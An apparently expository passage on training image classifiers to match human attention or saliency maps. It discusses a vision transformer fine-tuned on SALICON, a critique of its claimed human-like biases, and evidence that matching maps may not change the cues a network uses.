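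Training a network's map for the right label to match the features people mark may not be enough if its map for a wrong label looks the same. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland (2025) therefore trained networks for two-way decisions using both maps, assuming that the two should differ on those features. In tests that included detecting synthetic faces and abnormal chest X-rays, these networks performed better on new data than networks trained using only the map for the right label.

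### Fine-tuning a transformer on where people look

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on maps of where people direct their attention. The maps came from SALICON, a dataset that approximates gaze with a computer mouse. Knights used maps for 10,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for testing, and updated only the weights that control how image patches exchange information, about a third of the total.

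The training reduced the sum of two quantities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(h_{\text{new}}(x),\, h_{\text{old}}(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{human map},\ \text{attention rollout}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers from which the transformer's last part computes the labels. The first term, a mean squared difference, penalises any change in that list. The second pulls the attention rollout map towards the human map.

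To test whether the content of the human maps mattered, Knights trained a control network on the same maps but paired each photograph with another photograph's map. The control could still learn general habits, such as looking at the centre, but not where people look in a given scene. The network trained with the correct maps matched people better than both the control and the original network on all five measures, and its accuracy did not change. On ImageNet, the data were 222 times as likely under no change in accuracy as under a change. The evidence also favoured no change on distorted pictures and on ObjectNet, which controls for viewpoint, rotation and background.

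Knights also measured three habits of human gaze. The table's first two rows give the difference in average attention between the two kinds of region, and the third gives entropy, which is lower when attention is more concentrated.

| Measure | People | Original | Shuffled control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate minus inanimate | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small minus large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
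| Entropy (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Knights considers the objection that the network simply absorbed the human maps, and replies that the training did not target these habits directly. The reversal for small objects, in this view, is too large a qualitative change for mere copying. But copying would produce exactly this reversal. Suppose that the trained map is a mixture of a share $m$ of the human map and $1-m$ of the original one. The preference for small objects is then

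$$0.030\,m - 0.007\,(1-m)$$

which becomes positive once $m$ exceeds about 0.19. The habits are part of the human maps, so any network that learns to reproduce those maps will show them to some degree.

The same approach failed with a ResNet-50. Its correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights attributes this to convolutional networks lacking a separate attention mechanism. But the failure may instead come from this particular procedure, since the settings differed between the two experiments and the harmonizer improved a ResNet-50's agreement with people without lowering its accuracy.

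### Whether a matching map means that the cues changed

A network can acquire a more human-like map and still use the same cues. For gradient maps, a small construction proves it. Take a network with score $f$ and a photograph $x_0$, choose any vector $v$, and define a new score

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon \sin\!\Big(\frac{v \cdot (x - x_0)}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

The two scores never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as we like. But the gradient at $x_0$ changes from $\nabla f(x_0)$ to $\nabla f(x_0) + v$, so we can get any map we want by choosing $v$. The labels and the regions sufficient or necessary for them stay the same, except where two classes have almost equal scores. Training is unlikely to produce such a ripple, but the example shows that a matching gradient map is not proof by itself.

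The training procedure gives a reason to doubt that fine-tuning changed the cues the transformer uses. The first term of the training objective rewards keeping $h$ as it was, and the part of the network that turns $h$ into a label was fixed. If that term had reached zero for every possible picture, the network would have given the same scores as the original and used the same cues, whatever its attention map showed. It did not reach zero, and the training photographs included no masked or edited versions, so some cues may have changed. The unchanged accuracy can't settle this, because a network can get the same number of pictures right using different cues.

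Gradients and attention rollout also give conflicting results on whether harmonising the transformer brought it closer to people, so a change in only one of these maps isn't enough to prove that the model uses different cues.

Even a map that correctly shows where the network's evidence lies may leave a wrong cue in place. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) compared several training methods on handwritten digits with planted cues. In one set of pictures, a grey patch near the edge indicated the digit. In the other, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test pictures reversed the colours. The table gives the percentage of correct labels in the tests.

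| Training | Patch beside the digit | Colour of the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8 | 0.1 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the digit | 99.0 | 0.1 |
| Matching maps from a vision-language model | 96.2 | 64.9 |

Penalising gradients outside the digit almost eliminated the network's reliance on the patch, but did not reduce its reliance on the colour, because the colour is in the same place as the digit. Yang and colleagues did better by training the network to match only a thin band along the digit's outline. But the outline is also coloured, and the network still got about a third of the digits wrong.

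The patch result is good evidence that training on maps can change which cues a network uses, because it is based on the network's labels rather than its maps. A similar test for a harmonised duck classifier would use images of ducks on land and of empty ponds, and compare its labels before and after the extra training. If it still labels an empty pond "duck", its more human-like map only hides its reliance on the pond.
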